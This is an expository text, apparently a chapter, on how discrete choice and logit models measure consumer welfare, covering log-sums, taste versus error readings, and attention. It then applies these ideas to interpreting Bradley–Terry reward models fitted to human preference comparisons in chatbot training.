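*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) assumes almost nothing about attention except that each household considers at least some minimum number of options. It therefore gives a range of possible answers about households' preferences, where a stricter model would give one. The paper studies the deductibles that households chose for car collision insurance, meaning the part of a claim that the household pays itself. For example, a household with a 5% chance of a claim each year might pay $50 a year to lower its deductible by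 $250, which saves it $12.50 a year on average in claims. If it considered both options, it must be very averse to risk, but if it never considered the higher deductible, its choice is little evidence of its attitude to risk.

Barseghyan and colleagues found that low risk aversion and limited choice sets could explain the data, and that the choices of more than three in four households could not be explained without limited sets. In an earlier version of the paper, they also rejected a mixed logit model, in which tastes vary and everyone considers every option. These results depend on expected utility theory. A household that overestimated its chance of an accident could consider every deductible and still choose a low one.

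Their supplement shows how little attention and taste differ formally. An additive random utility model can represent an overlooked option by giving it a random term of minus infinity, while giving every option the household considers a random term of zero. The two accounts differ in the pattern these terms follow across menus and prices, and with few options there may not be enough of a pattern to tell them apart.

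Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, studies a single good that people either buy or don't. Everyone has the same preferences, but each person ignores the good if its price is above a personal threshold. Patel proves that this model can reproduce any sales data that come from people with different tastes and full attention, if income doesn't affect their choices. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's method can't tell these two explanations apart here, because it needs at least two goods when people can also buy nothing.

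Suppose everyone takes the good when it is free, nobody buys it at $10, and sales fall steadily in between. When the price rises from $4 to $6, buyers fall from 60 to 40 per 100 people. If tastes differ, the 20 who stop buying valued the good at between $4 and $6, and lose $1 each on average. If attention differs, all 20 value it at $10, like everyone else, and lose $6 each. Asking them to consider the good at $6 would separate the two explanations, since people who had ruled it out by price alone would now buy it.

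## Counting the random term in welfare: evidence from markets

In Patel's example, the same fall in sales could mean that 20 people lose $1 each or $6 each. Economists face a similar doubt whenever they use a random utility model to judge whether a price change, a new product or a ban leaves people better off, because they have to decide whether the random term is part of what a person gets from her choice. Most applied work counts all of it, using a formula called the log-sum.

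### The log-sum formula

The alarm clocks from Holman and Marley's proof also give the average utility that a chooser ends up with. An option's utility is minus the logarithm of the time at which its clock rings, so the chooser's utility is $-\ln T$, where $T$ is the time of the first ring. With a rate of $w_x = e^{v_x}$ for each option $x$, the chance that every clock is still silent at time $t$ is

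$$\prod_x e^{-w_x t} = e^{-Wt}, \qquad W = \sum_x w_x.$$

The wait for the first ring is therefore like the wait for a single clock with rate $W$. It equals $Y/W$, where $Y$ is a wait with rate 1, and

$$-\ln T = \ln W - \ln Y.$$

The term $-\ln Y$ is another Gumbel draw. It averages 0.577 whatever is on the menu, so modellers usually drop it, which amounts to shifting the random terms until they average zero. The chooser's expected utility is then the log-sum:

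$$\ln \sum_x e^{v_x}.$$

Rosen and Small (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, connected this kind of model to consumer surplus, the amount by which a good is worth more to a buyer than she pays for it. Take commuters for whom a dollar is worth 0.20 units of utility, as in the earlier example. Suppose that half of them drive and half take the bus, and the city then introduces a $3 toll on cars. If the toll crept up from zero, each extra cent would cost one cent to everyone still driving at that point. The average loss is therefore the share who drive, added up over every toll from $0 to $3:

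$$\int_0^3 \frac{1}{1+e^{0.2t}}\,dt = \frac{\ln(1+1) - \ln(1+e^{-0.6})}{0.2} \approx \$1.28.$$

Dividing the fall in the log-sum by the utility of a dollar converts it into money. Bierlaire's *Forecasting* shows that the same subtraction of log-sums also works when the utilities of several options change, in any order, and when options are added to or removed from the menu.

The division assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a commuter before and after the toll. *The Intuition Behind Income Effects of Price Changes in Discrete Choice Models* (Batley and Dekker, 2019) notes that policy analysts have widely adopted Rosen and Small's measure, although it applies only to a single choice without non-linear income effects. A $3 toll probably comes close to meeting these conditions, but a change in rent or tuition fees may not.

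### The same choices, valued both ways

Suppose someone chooses between two options with systematic utilities of 1 and 0. Under the logit formula, she chooses the first 73% of the time. On the taste reading, her expected utility is $\ln(e+1)$, or 1.31, which is higher than 1 because she takes the second option only when she likes it better. On the error reading, only the systematic part counts, so she gets $0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times 0 = 0.73$. She falls short of 1 because 27% of her choices are mistakes.

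Adding a third option that is also worth 0 lowers the better option's share to 58%. It raises the log-sum to $\ln(e+2)$, or 1.55, and lowers the expected systematic utility to 0.58. So the same choices imply that the longer menu makes her better off if the random term counts toward welfare and worse off if it does not.

The rational inattention model of Matějka and McKay gives a third pair of numbers. Suppose she knows that one option is worth 1 and the others nothing, but not which one it is, and learning about them takes effort. If the cost of information is 1, she makes the same choices as before, but she also spends effort worth 0.11 with two options and 0.12 with three.

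| What counts as welfare | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic utility and random term | 1.31 | 1.55 |
| Systematic utility only | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Systematic utility minus the effort of choosing | 0.62 | 0.45 |

The logit formula can be rearranged to show where the difference between the first two rows comes from. If $L$ is the log-sum, then $\ln P(x) = v_x - L$, so $L = v_x - \ln P(x)$ for every option. Averaging over her choices gives

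$$L = \sum_x P(x)\,v_x + \sum_x P(x)\big(-\ln P(x)\big).$$

The last sum is the entropy of her choices, which is 0.58 for the two options and 0.98 for the three. On the taste reading, entropy measures how much she gains by being able to pick what suits her at the time. On the error reading, it has no value. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (Feng, Li and Wang, 2015) describes an equivalent model in which one representative agent divides up a whole population's choices. The agent maximizes average systematic utility plus a reward for diversification, which for logit is exactly the entropy. Someone who liked mixtures for their own sake, as a few participants in the randomisation experiments seemed to, would have a reason to count the entropy in welfare.

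Whether more randomness is good also depends on the reading. If the scale of the random term were halved, she would take the better of the two options 88% of the time. Her expected utility would rise from 0.73 to 0.88 on the error reading but fall from 1.31 to 1.06 on the taste reading.

The gap can be smaller for price changes. The $3 toll costs commuters an average of $1.06 on the error reading and $1.28 on the taste reading, because on the error reading those who switch to an equally good bus lose nothing. The gap matters more when one option is worse. Suppose a city adds a 10-cent charge to the option worth 0 in the two-option menu, and a dollar is again worth 0.20. On the taste reading, the charge costs people an average of about 2.7 cents, since 27% of them pay it. On the error reading, it costs them only about 0.7 cents, because it leads some people to switch from the worse option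 to the better one. The charge also raises about 2.7 cents per person. If the city returned that money, people would be about 2 cents better off on the error reading and no better off on the taste reading.

### Why a copy seems to create value

Even if the third option in the example were an exact copy of the second, the log-sum would still rise by 0.24, because logit gives every new option an independent random draw, and the best of three draws is higher on average than the best of two.

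McFadden (2017), in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, gives a formula for the measured welfare gain in a plain logit model when new products arrive and the old ones stay the same. The gain is the scale of the random term times $-\ln(1-s)$, where $s$ is the new products' market share. For a small share, this is roughly the scale times the share. So a product that wins 5% of the market adds the same measured value whether it is a breakthrough or an old product in a new color.

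Painting half of the red buses blue raises the log-sum from $\ln 2$ to $\ln 3$. At $5 per unit of utility, the paint alone appears to be worth $2.03 per commuter per trip. Painting some buses green would add another $1.44, and each new color after that would add a further gain.

Economists have tried several remedies. Daniel Ackerberg and Marc Rysman argued in 2005 that as products crowd a market, each new one adds less variety than the last. An adjustment based on this idea subtracts $\ln 2$ from the utility of each bus once there are two colors. The exponentials for driving, red buses and blue buses are then 1, ½ and ½. Half the commuters still drive, and the log-sum stays at $\ln 2$.

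Steven Berry and Ariel Pakes went further in 2007 and dropped the random term attached to each product. In their model, people differ only in how much they value characteristics such as speed, space and price, so a copy with the same characteristics adds nothing to welfare. The model also implies that nobody buys a product that is worse than another in every respect. If some people do buy one, the analyst has to assume that it has some advantage missing from the data.

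Amil Petrin's 2002 study of the minivan, which Chrysler introduced in 1984, shows how much the treatment of the random term can affect estimates of welfare. Petrin used four models of increasing detail to estimate how much money would have compensated the 1984 buyers for not having minivans. The figures are averages per buyer in 1982–84 dollars.

| Model | Gain from measured features | Gain from the random term | Total gain |
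|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | −$81,469 | $95,121 | $13,652 |
| Logit, allowing for higher prices on cars with appealing unmeasured features | −$44,249 | $51,663 | $7,414 |
| Tastes for features vary between people | −$820 | $3,991 | $3,171 |
| The same, with survey data on who bought which vehicles | $851 | $396 | $1,247 |

In the plain logit model, few people buy minivans because minivans have low utility apart from the random term, so those who do buy one must have drawn very large random terms. Once the model includes data on buyers' incomes and family sizes, it can attribute the purchases to large families' liking for space, and the estimated gain to consumers from minivans falls by more than 90%. About a third of the remaining gain still comes from the random term, and someone who took that term to be error would not count that third.

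### Who gains depends on whether the random term lasts

An economist who counts the random term in full still has to decide whether a person keeps the same draw of it when the market changes. McFadden illustrates this with a price-fixing agreement that raised the price of a tablet computer from $90 to $110. In his simulated population, 43% buy at the higher price and about 55% would buy at the lower one. With no random term, ending the agreement is worth an average of $9.84 per person. People who bought at $110 gain about $20 each, and those who did not buy gain $2.24 on average, because some of them would have bought at $90.

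He then adds random terms with a scale of $64, large enough to dominate many decisions.

| Random terms | Gain per buyer | Gain per non-buyer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $19.96 | $2.24 | $9.84 |
| the same at both prices | $19.96 | $1.22 | $9.73 |
| all redrawn when the price changes | $11.69 | $8.46 | $9.93 |
| redrawn for buying the tablet but not for going without | −$9.09 | $25.56 | $10.37 |

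The average gain hardly changes, but its division between buyers and non-buyers does. Many people who bought at $110 had an unusually favorable draw for the tablet, and a new draw is likely to be less favorable. In the last row, a price cut therefore harms the people who were paying the high price. McFadden advises rejecting the assumption of a new draw unless there is compelling evidence for it. A court that wanted to compensate buyers would therefore need to know whether the random term is a lasting difference between people or changes with each purchase.

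In this paper, McFadden calls the random terms "approximation elements added for convenience" and recommends changing the model to reduce their contribution if they substantially affect the results.

### Correcting known mistakes

Economists can also correct for specific mistakes and leave the rest of the random term unchanged. Train (2015), in *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ*, explains how to calculate consumer surplus when a product differs from what buyers expected, for example to assess damages for false advertising. In McFadden's notation, a person's experienced utility is the utility she expected plus the difference between what the chosen product delivered and what it promised.

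Suppose advertising makes people value an option at 1 when it is really worth 0.4, and the alternative is worth 0. They expect 1.31 on average, but they choose the advertised option 73% of the time and get 0.6 less than they expected each time they do, which leaves them with an average of 0.87. If they had known the truth, some would have chosen the alternative, and their log-sum would have been $\ln(e^{0.4}+1)$, or 0.91. If a unit of utility is worth $5, being misinformed cost each person 19 cents on average, but they got $2.19 less than they were promised. So a court's award could vary more than tenfold depending on whether the comparison is with honest advertising or with a product as good as advertised.

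McFadden gives reasons for caution about judging welfare by people's experiences instead of their expectations. Market choices carry information about what people expected, but there is often no reliable way to find out what they experienced. People who know they will be compensated for bad outcomes may also take more risks and choose less carefully. He therefore thinks expected utility is arguably the right standard for well-informed people who can insure against risks, while a regulator may be justified in stepping in for people who are badly informed or can't look after their own interests.

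### Counting only part of the random term

Some economists count only a fraction of the disturbance toward welfare. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) describes a model of default options, such as the pension plan an employee gets if she does nothing, that Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck published in 2022. In the model, people choose as if every other option carried an extra cost. The real part of this cost, such as time spent on paperwork, counts toward welfare. The rest is a mistake and does not count.

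Suppose an employee stays in the default plan although another would be worth $100 more to her, and she behaves as if switching cost $150. She is right to stay if more than two-thirds of that $150 is a real cost to her. If none of it is, she loses $100 by staying.

The same idea applies to the random term in logit. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of it that counts toward welfare. Because the average random term of the chosen option equals the entropy, expected welfare is

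$$\sum_x P(x)\,v_x + \theta \sum_x P(x)\big(-\ln P(x)\big).$$

If we count half of the random term, the menu of two options is worth 1.02 and the menu of three is worth 1.06, so the third option still helps a little. The two menus are equally good when $\theta$ is about 39%. Below that, the chooser is better off without the third option.

### Removing options from people who err

Manski and Sheshinski treat the random term as error and ask which options a planner should offer. In their model, people have stable, differing preferences but misjudge utilities by a random amount, and welfare is the true utility of what they choose. If everyone had the same known preferences, the planner could require the best option. If people's choices were unrelated to their preferences, requiring the option with the highest average utility would be at least as good as letting them choose. Between these extremes,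 removing an option helps people for whom it is the worst and hurts people for whom it is the best. With logit errors, removing it can either help or hurt people who rank it in between.

They illustrate this with three stores on a street at positions 0.5, 1 and 1.6, and three people who live at −0.5, 1 and 2. Each person's utility is minus the square of the distance to the store they visit. The table gives average welfare for four of the seven possible sets of open stores, with the best one in bold. The other three sets are not the best at any of these scales.

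| Scale of the errors | Middle store only | Left and middle | Left and right | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **−1.08** | −1.10 | −1.27 | −1.21 |
| 5 | −1.08 | **−1.07** | −1.15 | −1.12 |
| 1 | −1.08 | −0.89 | **−0.60** | −0.70 |
| 1/3 | −1.08 | −0.71 | −0.49 | **−0.46** |

As people get better at choosing, the planner should sometimes close a store. The middle store is the best single store for people who choose almost at random, but it should close when errors are moderate and reopen when they are small. At a scale of 1, keeping it open helps the person who lives next to it but leads the other two to visit it by mistake too often.

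To find the right set, a planner would need to know people's true utilities and the size of their errors, and Manski and Sheshinski doubt that planners often do. They criticize behavioral economists for claiming to have found optimal policies without that knowledge. They point out that experiments usually measure how often people err but provide little evidence of how much they lose by it. In an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people's choices between two disease-control programs depended heavily on the wording, but both programs saved the same number of lives on average. Someone who cared only about that average would lose nothing by choosing either.

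### The ranking closest to the choices

In 2015, Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed a way to find a person's welfare ranking without modeling her errors. For each candidate ranking, they count the available options ranked above the one she chose, and add up these counts over all her choices. Choosing the second-best option counts as one swap, and choosing the third-best counts as two. The ranking with the smallest total is the closest to her behavior, and the total measures how far she departs from it.

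Ranking tea above coffee requires 100 swaps over Mara's 400 mornings, and the opposite ranking requires 300, so the method puts tea first. It treats the 100 coffees as departures from her ranking, which makes it a form of the error reading, and it recovers the right ranking if she always chooses better options more often than worse ones. That condition fails at her supermarket shelf, where she often misses the jasmine tea that she likes better than black tea, so the method would rank black tea above jasmine.

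The method also only ranks options. To judge whether a toll or a new product is worth its cost, an economist needs to know how much better one option is than another.

### What sales can show about error

Recent work on the taste reading no longer needs logit. In the toll example, a person loses more than $1 exactly when she would still drive at a toll of $1. The share who lose more than $1 is therefore the share who drive at that toll, and the demand curve gives the whole distribution of losses. Half the commuters lose nothing, 45% lose more than $1, 40% lose more than $2 and 35% lose the full $3. An economist can calculate this distribution from the observed shares at each price, whatever formula the shares follow.

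Capéau, De Sadeleer and Maes (2025), in *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice*, extend this approach from gains and losses to levels of welfare. One of their measures is the income that would make a person as well off as she is now if she faced fixed reference prices. They prove that the distribution of this measure follows from choice probabilities at other prices, with no restriction on how people's preferences differ. With data that follow the same people over time, an economist can also find out whether those who gain from a price change were already better off. Data from a single period give only upper and lower bounds.

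These results assume that all the unobserved variation reflects preferences and that a price change does not alter those preferences. Patel's model of attention can produce the same demand curve with a very different distribution of losses, so dropping the logit formula does not determine whether the variation is taste or error.

More sales data of the same kind would not help economists choose $\theta$ for partial counting either. A person who chooses the option with the highest $v + \varepsilon$ buys the same things whatever $\theta$ is, because the economist uses $\theta$ only to calculate welfare. Two economists who set it at 20% and 80% would predict the same sales in every market but disagree about whether to allow the third option.

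Market data can, however, narrow the dispute over whether to count the random term. With Petrin's survey data, most of the minivan's value moved from the random term to preferences for measured features. Repeated purchases can also help because, as McFadden notes, economists need several choices per person to separate lasting differences between people from fluctuations within each person. As in the laboratory, though, either kind of variation could still be error.

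To identify a choice as a mistake, economists need evidence from outside the market. McFadden describes a way to do this for health insurance. People's choices between plans with different premiums and copayments show what medical costs they seem to expect, and economists can compare these with data on actual costs. Suppose a woman expects medical costs of $2,000 a year. She turns down a plan with a $2,000 premium and a 20% copayment because she would pay $2,400 in total. If people like her actually have average costs of $3,000, the plan would have cost her $2,600 on average, saving her $400 a year. This method finds errors caused by wrong beliefs about medical costs. If she also dislikes the insurer, or ticked the wrong box, the effect on her choice stays in the random term.

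## What a Bradley–Terry reward model is fitted to

AI developers can't write down everything that makes a chatbot's response good, but they can ask people which of two responses is better, fit Bradley–Terry scores to the answers, and train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The score plays the role that welfare plays in a market study, because it is the quantity that developers try to raise.

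### Two responses and one label

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard method. The developer gives a language model a prompt, such as a request to explain mortgages, and samples two responses. An annotator, meaning a person paid or asked to compare responses, marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model is usually another language model, adapted to read a prompt and a response and output a single number, $r$. It predicts that the annotator will choose response 1 with probability

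$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, which for each comparison is

$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. If an annotator saw one pair 100 times and chose response 1 on 75 of them, the total loss would be smallest when response 1 scored 1.1 points higher, because the model would then predict the observed share of 75%.

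*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes no prediction. Prompts are like menus that share no options, and each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero point. So an explanation of mortgages that scores 3 is not necessarily better of its kind than a birthday poem that scores 1.

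In practice, nobody sees the same pair 100 times. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), a paper on training chatbots directly from comparisons, notes that preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. The network predicts 75% for a new pair because of how annotators judged other pairs with similar features. This means that among 100 different pairs with a gap of 1.1, the higher-scoring response should win about 75. The annotator might be certain about all 100 and never change an answer, if her reasons depend on something the network doesn't detect, such as a factual error. The randomness would then come from information the network lacks, just as McFadden and Manski attributed it to information the analyst lacks.

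Fitting scores to comparisons is only statistics, since any set of comparisons has scores that predict it best. The claim about people is the assumption that each response has a latent strength and that choices are, in Lambert's words, "a noisy reflection of these underlying strengths". Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation. Training would still produce scores if the assumption were false.

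### The closest Bradley–Terry distribution

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what those scores would be. They start from the data, without assuming that anyone holds latent scores. Let $P(x, a, b)$ be the probability that a comparison drawn from the dataset has prompt $x$, with response $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected. Then $a$ wins a share

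$$\omega(a \text{ over } b \mid x) = \frac{P(x,a,b)}{P(x,a,b) + P(x,b,a)}$$

of its comparisons with $b$. They call these shares the conditional preference distribution. Every dataset has one, whoever or whatever produced the labels. A Bradley–Terry score can reproduce it exactly when some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{P(x,a,b)}{P(x,b,a)} = \frac{h(x,a)}{h(x,b)}$$

for every pair in the data. The score is then $\ln h$.

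The condition holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, for example when a developer uses no annotators and labels every response from a strong model as chosen and every response from a weak model as rejected.

| Response | Share of the strong model's output | Share of the weak model's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
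| C | 10% | 50% | −1.6 |

A is chosen over C in 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of the data, and C over A in 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The odds are 15 to 1, as the score gap of 2.7 predicts. Every other pair of responses fits too, although nobody has compared any responses. So a perfect Bradley–Terry fit is not evidence that a person holds the fitted values. The fit depends on the chosen and rejected responses being independent, which can fail if the developer makes each chosen response by editing the rejected one.

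When the condition fails, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry distribution. To see why, take one pair with an observed share $\omega$ and a predicted share $p$. Its average loss is

$$-\omega\ln p - (1-\omega)\ln(1-p),$$

which equals

$$\big[-\omega\ln\omega - (1-\omega)\ln(1-\omega)\big] + \left[\omega\ln\frac{\omega}{p} + (1-\omega)\ln\frac{1-\omega}{1-p}\right].$$

The first bracket depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $p$ is from $\omega$, which is zero only when the two are equal. The total loss sums both terms over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the Bradley–Terry probabilities with the smallest average divergence from the data. The proof assumes nothing about annotators' mental processes.

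The hiring committee's 67% votes form a cycle, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss stays at 0.69 no matter how many votes are added, whereas a model that predicts each pair separately could reach 0.64.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on simulated comparisons of 16 items. One dataset followed a Bradley–Terry model, and they altered the other so that it violated the model but had the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the estimates came close to those scores in both datasets. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first dataset and 6.6 in the second. A developer can therefore estimate the scores precisely and still describe the annotators' preferences inaccurately.

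The weighting also lets the developer influence the scores unintentionally. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever no Bradley–Terry score fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting score depends on how the developer sampled the responses. Two developers could show the same annotator the same responses in different proportions and get different scores.

### Close responses and hidden differences

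A near-even split can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see. Two summaries of a contract may read equally well although one of them omits a penalty clause. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of choosing one response over another as

$$\eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value the annotator would find after considering everything relevant, and $\beta$ is the attention the annotator gives the comparison. The default, $\eta$, is a pull toward one response for other reasons, such as its position or format. The form resembles the rational inattention formula, but Xing assumes it for the labels rather than deriving it.

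If there is no default, a value gap of 0.2 with an attention of 1 gives log-odds of 0.2, so the better response wins 55% of the time. A value gap of 4 with an attention of 0.05 gives the same log-odds. The reward model assigns a reward gap of 0.2 to both pairs.

Collecting more labels of the same kind does not separate these cases. Even with no defaults, any set of values that puts the majority choice ahead in every pair can fit the data, given suitable attention levels. If defaults can vary freely too, any values can fit. Even finding out which response is better can take many labels. When $\beta\Delta$ is 0.2 in size, Xing's bound implies that keeping the risk of picking the wrong response below 5% takes at least about 81 labels. Halving the attention raises that to about 324.

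When attention differs between pairs, there may also be no Bradley–Terry score that fits the choice probabilities. Xing shows that such a score exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, which is Luce's product rule in logarithms. Equal attention across pairs meets this condition because it only multiplies all the values by the same number, but uneven attention generally does not.

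In Xing's example, three responses, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be worded so similarly that a reader comparing them would easily notice C's mistake, while A might take a different approach that the reader would have to check against the source.

| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
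| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The better response wins the majority in every pair, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the shares. Such scores would make the log-odds from A to B, B to C and back to A sum to zero, and here they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.

If the annotator judges every pair equally often, the best fit must reproduce the total wins of each response. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120, B wins 40 + 88 = 128 and C wins 52. Setting C's score to zero leaves two equations:

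$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A) = 1.20, \qquad \sigma(r_B - r_A) + \sigma(r_B) = 1.28.$$

The solution is $r_A \approx 0.98$ and $r_B \approx 1.11$. The reward model ranks B first, although A is the best response and beats both others. B scores higher because its win over C is so easy to see.

In this example, the ranking also depends on how often the developer samples each pair. If the developer shows A and B together twice as often as the other pairs, A wins 180 of its 300 comparisons and B wins 168 of its 300, so A moves to the top even though the annotator and the responses are the same.

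Comparisons can pass the cycle test and still produce misleading scores. If attention is constant and the annotator gives every well-formatted response a bonus, the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle, and a Bradley–Terry score fits perfectly. That score is the response's value multiplied by the attention, plus the bonus if the response is well formatted, so a well-formatted response can outrank a better one.

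### Arena votes, response times and gaze

Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Of the 57,477 votes on 64 models, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models remained after Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of their total variation. In votes simulated from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, sampling noise alone produced 2.5% on average and reached 4.2% in fewer than one simulation in a hundred.

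The misfit is real but small. Predicting the votes from scores loses about 0.0034 bits per vote, or only about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to a p-value of 0.06. Uneven attention could cause the misfit, but so could combining votes from many people and prompts, because people who are each consistent can produce a cycle when their votes are combined. The votes also rank whole language models, whereas a reward model scores single responses.

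For direct evidence about attention, Xing used a perceptual experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap on every trial. Some people were up to six times as sensitive to the same gap as others. Each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 rise in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real advantage. People may look longer at what they are already about to choose, so the gaze need not have caused the choice.

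A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but almost none about how much better it was. Response times carried about 0.035 bits per trial on the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. On simulated data, it matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. But the simulation generated response times from the true gaps, and real response times won't track the true gap when the annotator doesn't notice a difference. An annotator who misses the penalty clause may take a long time because the two summaries look equally good, or decide at once because one reads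 better, and in either case her response time doesn't depend on the clause.

### Noise that differs between prompts

Annotators may also be more erratic on some prompts than on others. Khorasani and colleagues let the spread of the random term depend on the prompt. If the spread is $q(x)$ for prompt $x$, and the two responses have rewards $r(x,1)$ and $r(x,2)$, the probability of choosing response 1 is

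$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,1) - r(x,2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

Suppose one prompt is a precise request to fix a line of code and another is a vague request to write something nice for a sister. If the reward gap between two responses is 1.1 and the noise scale is 1 on the first prompt, and the gap is 2.2 and the noise scale is 2 on the second, labelers prefer the better response 75% of the time on both. These preference rates depend only on the ratio of gap to noise scale, so fitting an ordinary reward model gives a gap of 1.1 for each prompt.

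The scale problem matters in practice because the developer trains one chatbot on all the prompts. A single scale for all prompts is only a choice of units, but if the scale varies between prompts, the same score gap represents different amounts of value.

Developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving away from its original behavior. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tests an idealized form of this training, which multiplies each response's original probability by e raised to a multiple of its score, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the chatbot originally gave two responses equally often and the multiple is 1. A score gap of 1.1 moves it to a 75–25 split, while a gap of 2.2 would move it to 90–10. On the vague prompt, training therefore stops at 75–25, although the true gap would give 90–10.

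A modeller can always fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), for example, defines a response's reward as a weighted sum of several rewards, with weights that add up to one. This fixes the size of the noise, but that size would be different under a different convention.

Outside information about strength of preference can do more. Some datasets record whether the annotator found the chosen response slightly or much better, and Khorasani and colleagues turn these labels into margins. The number that goes into the logistic curve becomes the reward gap minus the margin, divided by $q$. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a known margin of 1. Adding the numbers for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third cancels the unknown reward gaps, because the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two. What remains is

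$$\frac{-1 - 1 + 1}{q} = -\frac{1}{q},$$

which determines $q$. If the margin between A and C were 2, the margins would cancel as well and $q$ would stay unknown.

The result requires margins in known units of reward, but "much better" doesn't specify a number of units. It also requires at least two comparisons for a prompt, but most prompts in the training data had only one pair of responses. Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate the noise by pooling prompts with similar features, and they don't assume that the estimate equals the annotators' real noise.

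### What one annotator's score means

Suppose a reward model fitted only to the labels of one annotator, Mara, puts response A 1.1 above response B, so it predicts that she will favor B 25% of the time. On the error reading, each response has a fixed value to her, and the labels favoring B are mistakes. The 1.1 is the difference in value divided by the spread of her errors in judging it.

AI researchers often adopt this reading under the name Boltzmann rationality. It is true by construction in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, where Aouad and colleagues replaced the human with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They used its scores as the hidden "gold" reward and drew noisy labels from them with the Bradley–Terry formula. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% were the reverse of the noise-free labels.

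*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that under Boltzmann rationality, Mara's choice probabilities determine the value of everything she compares up to a constant, provided that the developer knows the size of the noise. If she never made a mistake, A would win every time, which would show only that the gap is positive. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes this and adds that many kinds of noise other than Boltzmann noise would not reveal the size of the gap either. On the error reading, then, the score's information about strength of preference comes from an assumption about how quickly her mistakes become rarer as the gap grows.

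On the taste reading, the same score difference of 1.1 means that Mara prefers A on 75% of occasions and B, the lower-scoring response, on the other 25%. None of her labels are wrong, and there is no gold reward that they measure with error. The scores summarize her preferences over many occasions.

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) offer an interpretation that fits this reading well. They assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over all possible responses and chooses between two of them by Luce's rule, with their probabilities in $p^*$ as the weights. They prove that the best-fitting reward is then $\log p^*$ plus a constant. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons, a small network recovered a preference distribution with two separate peaks. Under this interpretation, a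 reward gap of 1.1 means that A is about three times as probable as B in Mara's distribution. As with any logit fit, this doesn't establish that her tastes vary.

The readings do differ about what would happen if Mara had more time. If her mistakes come from haste, an hour with each pair should make her choices more consistent and push the fitted scores further apart. If she wants different things on different days, A should still win about 75% of the time.

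## Pooling the comparisons of people who disagree

Developers usually fit a reward model to labels pooled from many people, typically without names, and the model gives each response a single score. The gap between two scores then describes the group but may not describe any of its members.

### Why a mixture of logit models is not a logit model

Pooled comparisons can violate the Bradley–Terry formula even when every annotator follows it exactly. Suppose Mara and Omar compare three explanations of mortgages, A, B and C. Mara's scores for them are 4.4, 2.2 and 0. Omar finds them equally good and picks at random. Each supplies half the labels.

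| Comparison | Mara | Omar | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B over C | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| A over C | 99% | 50% | 74% |

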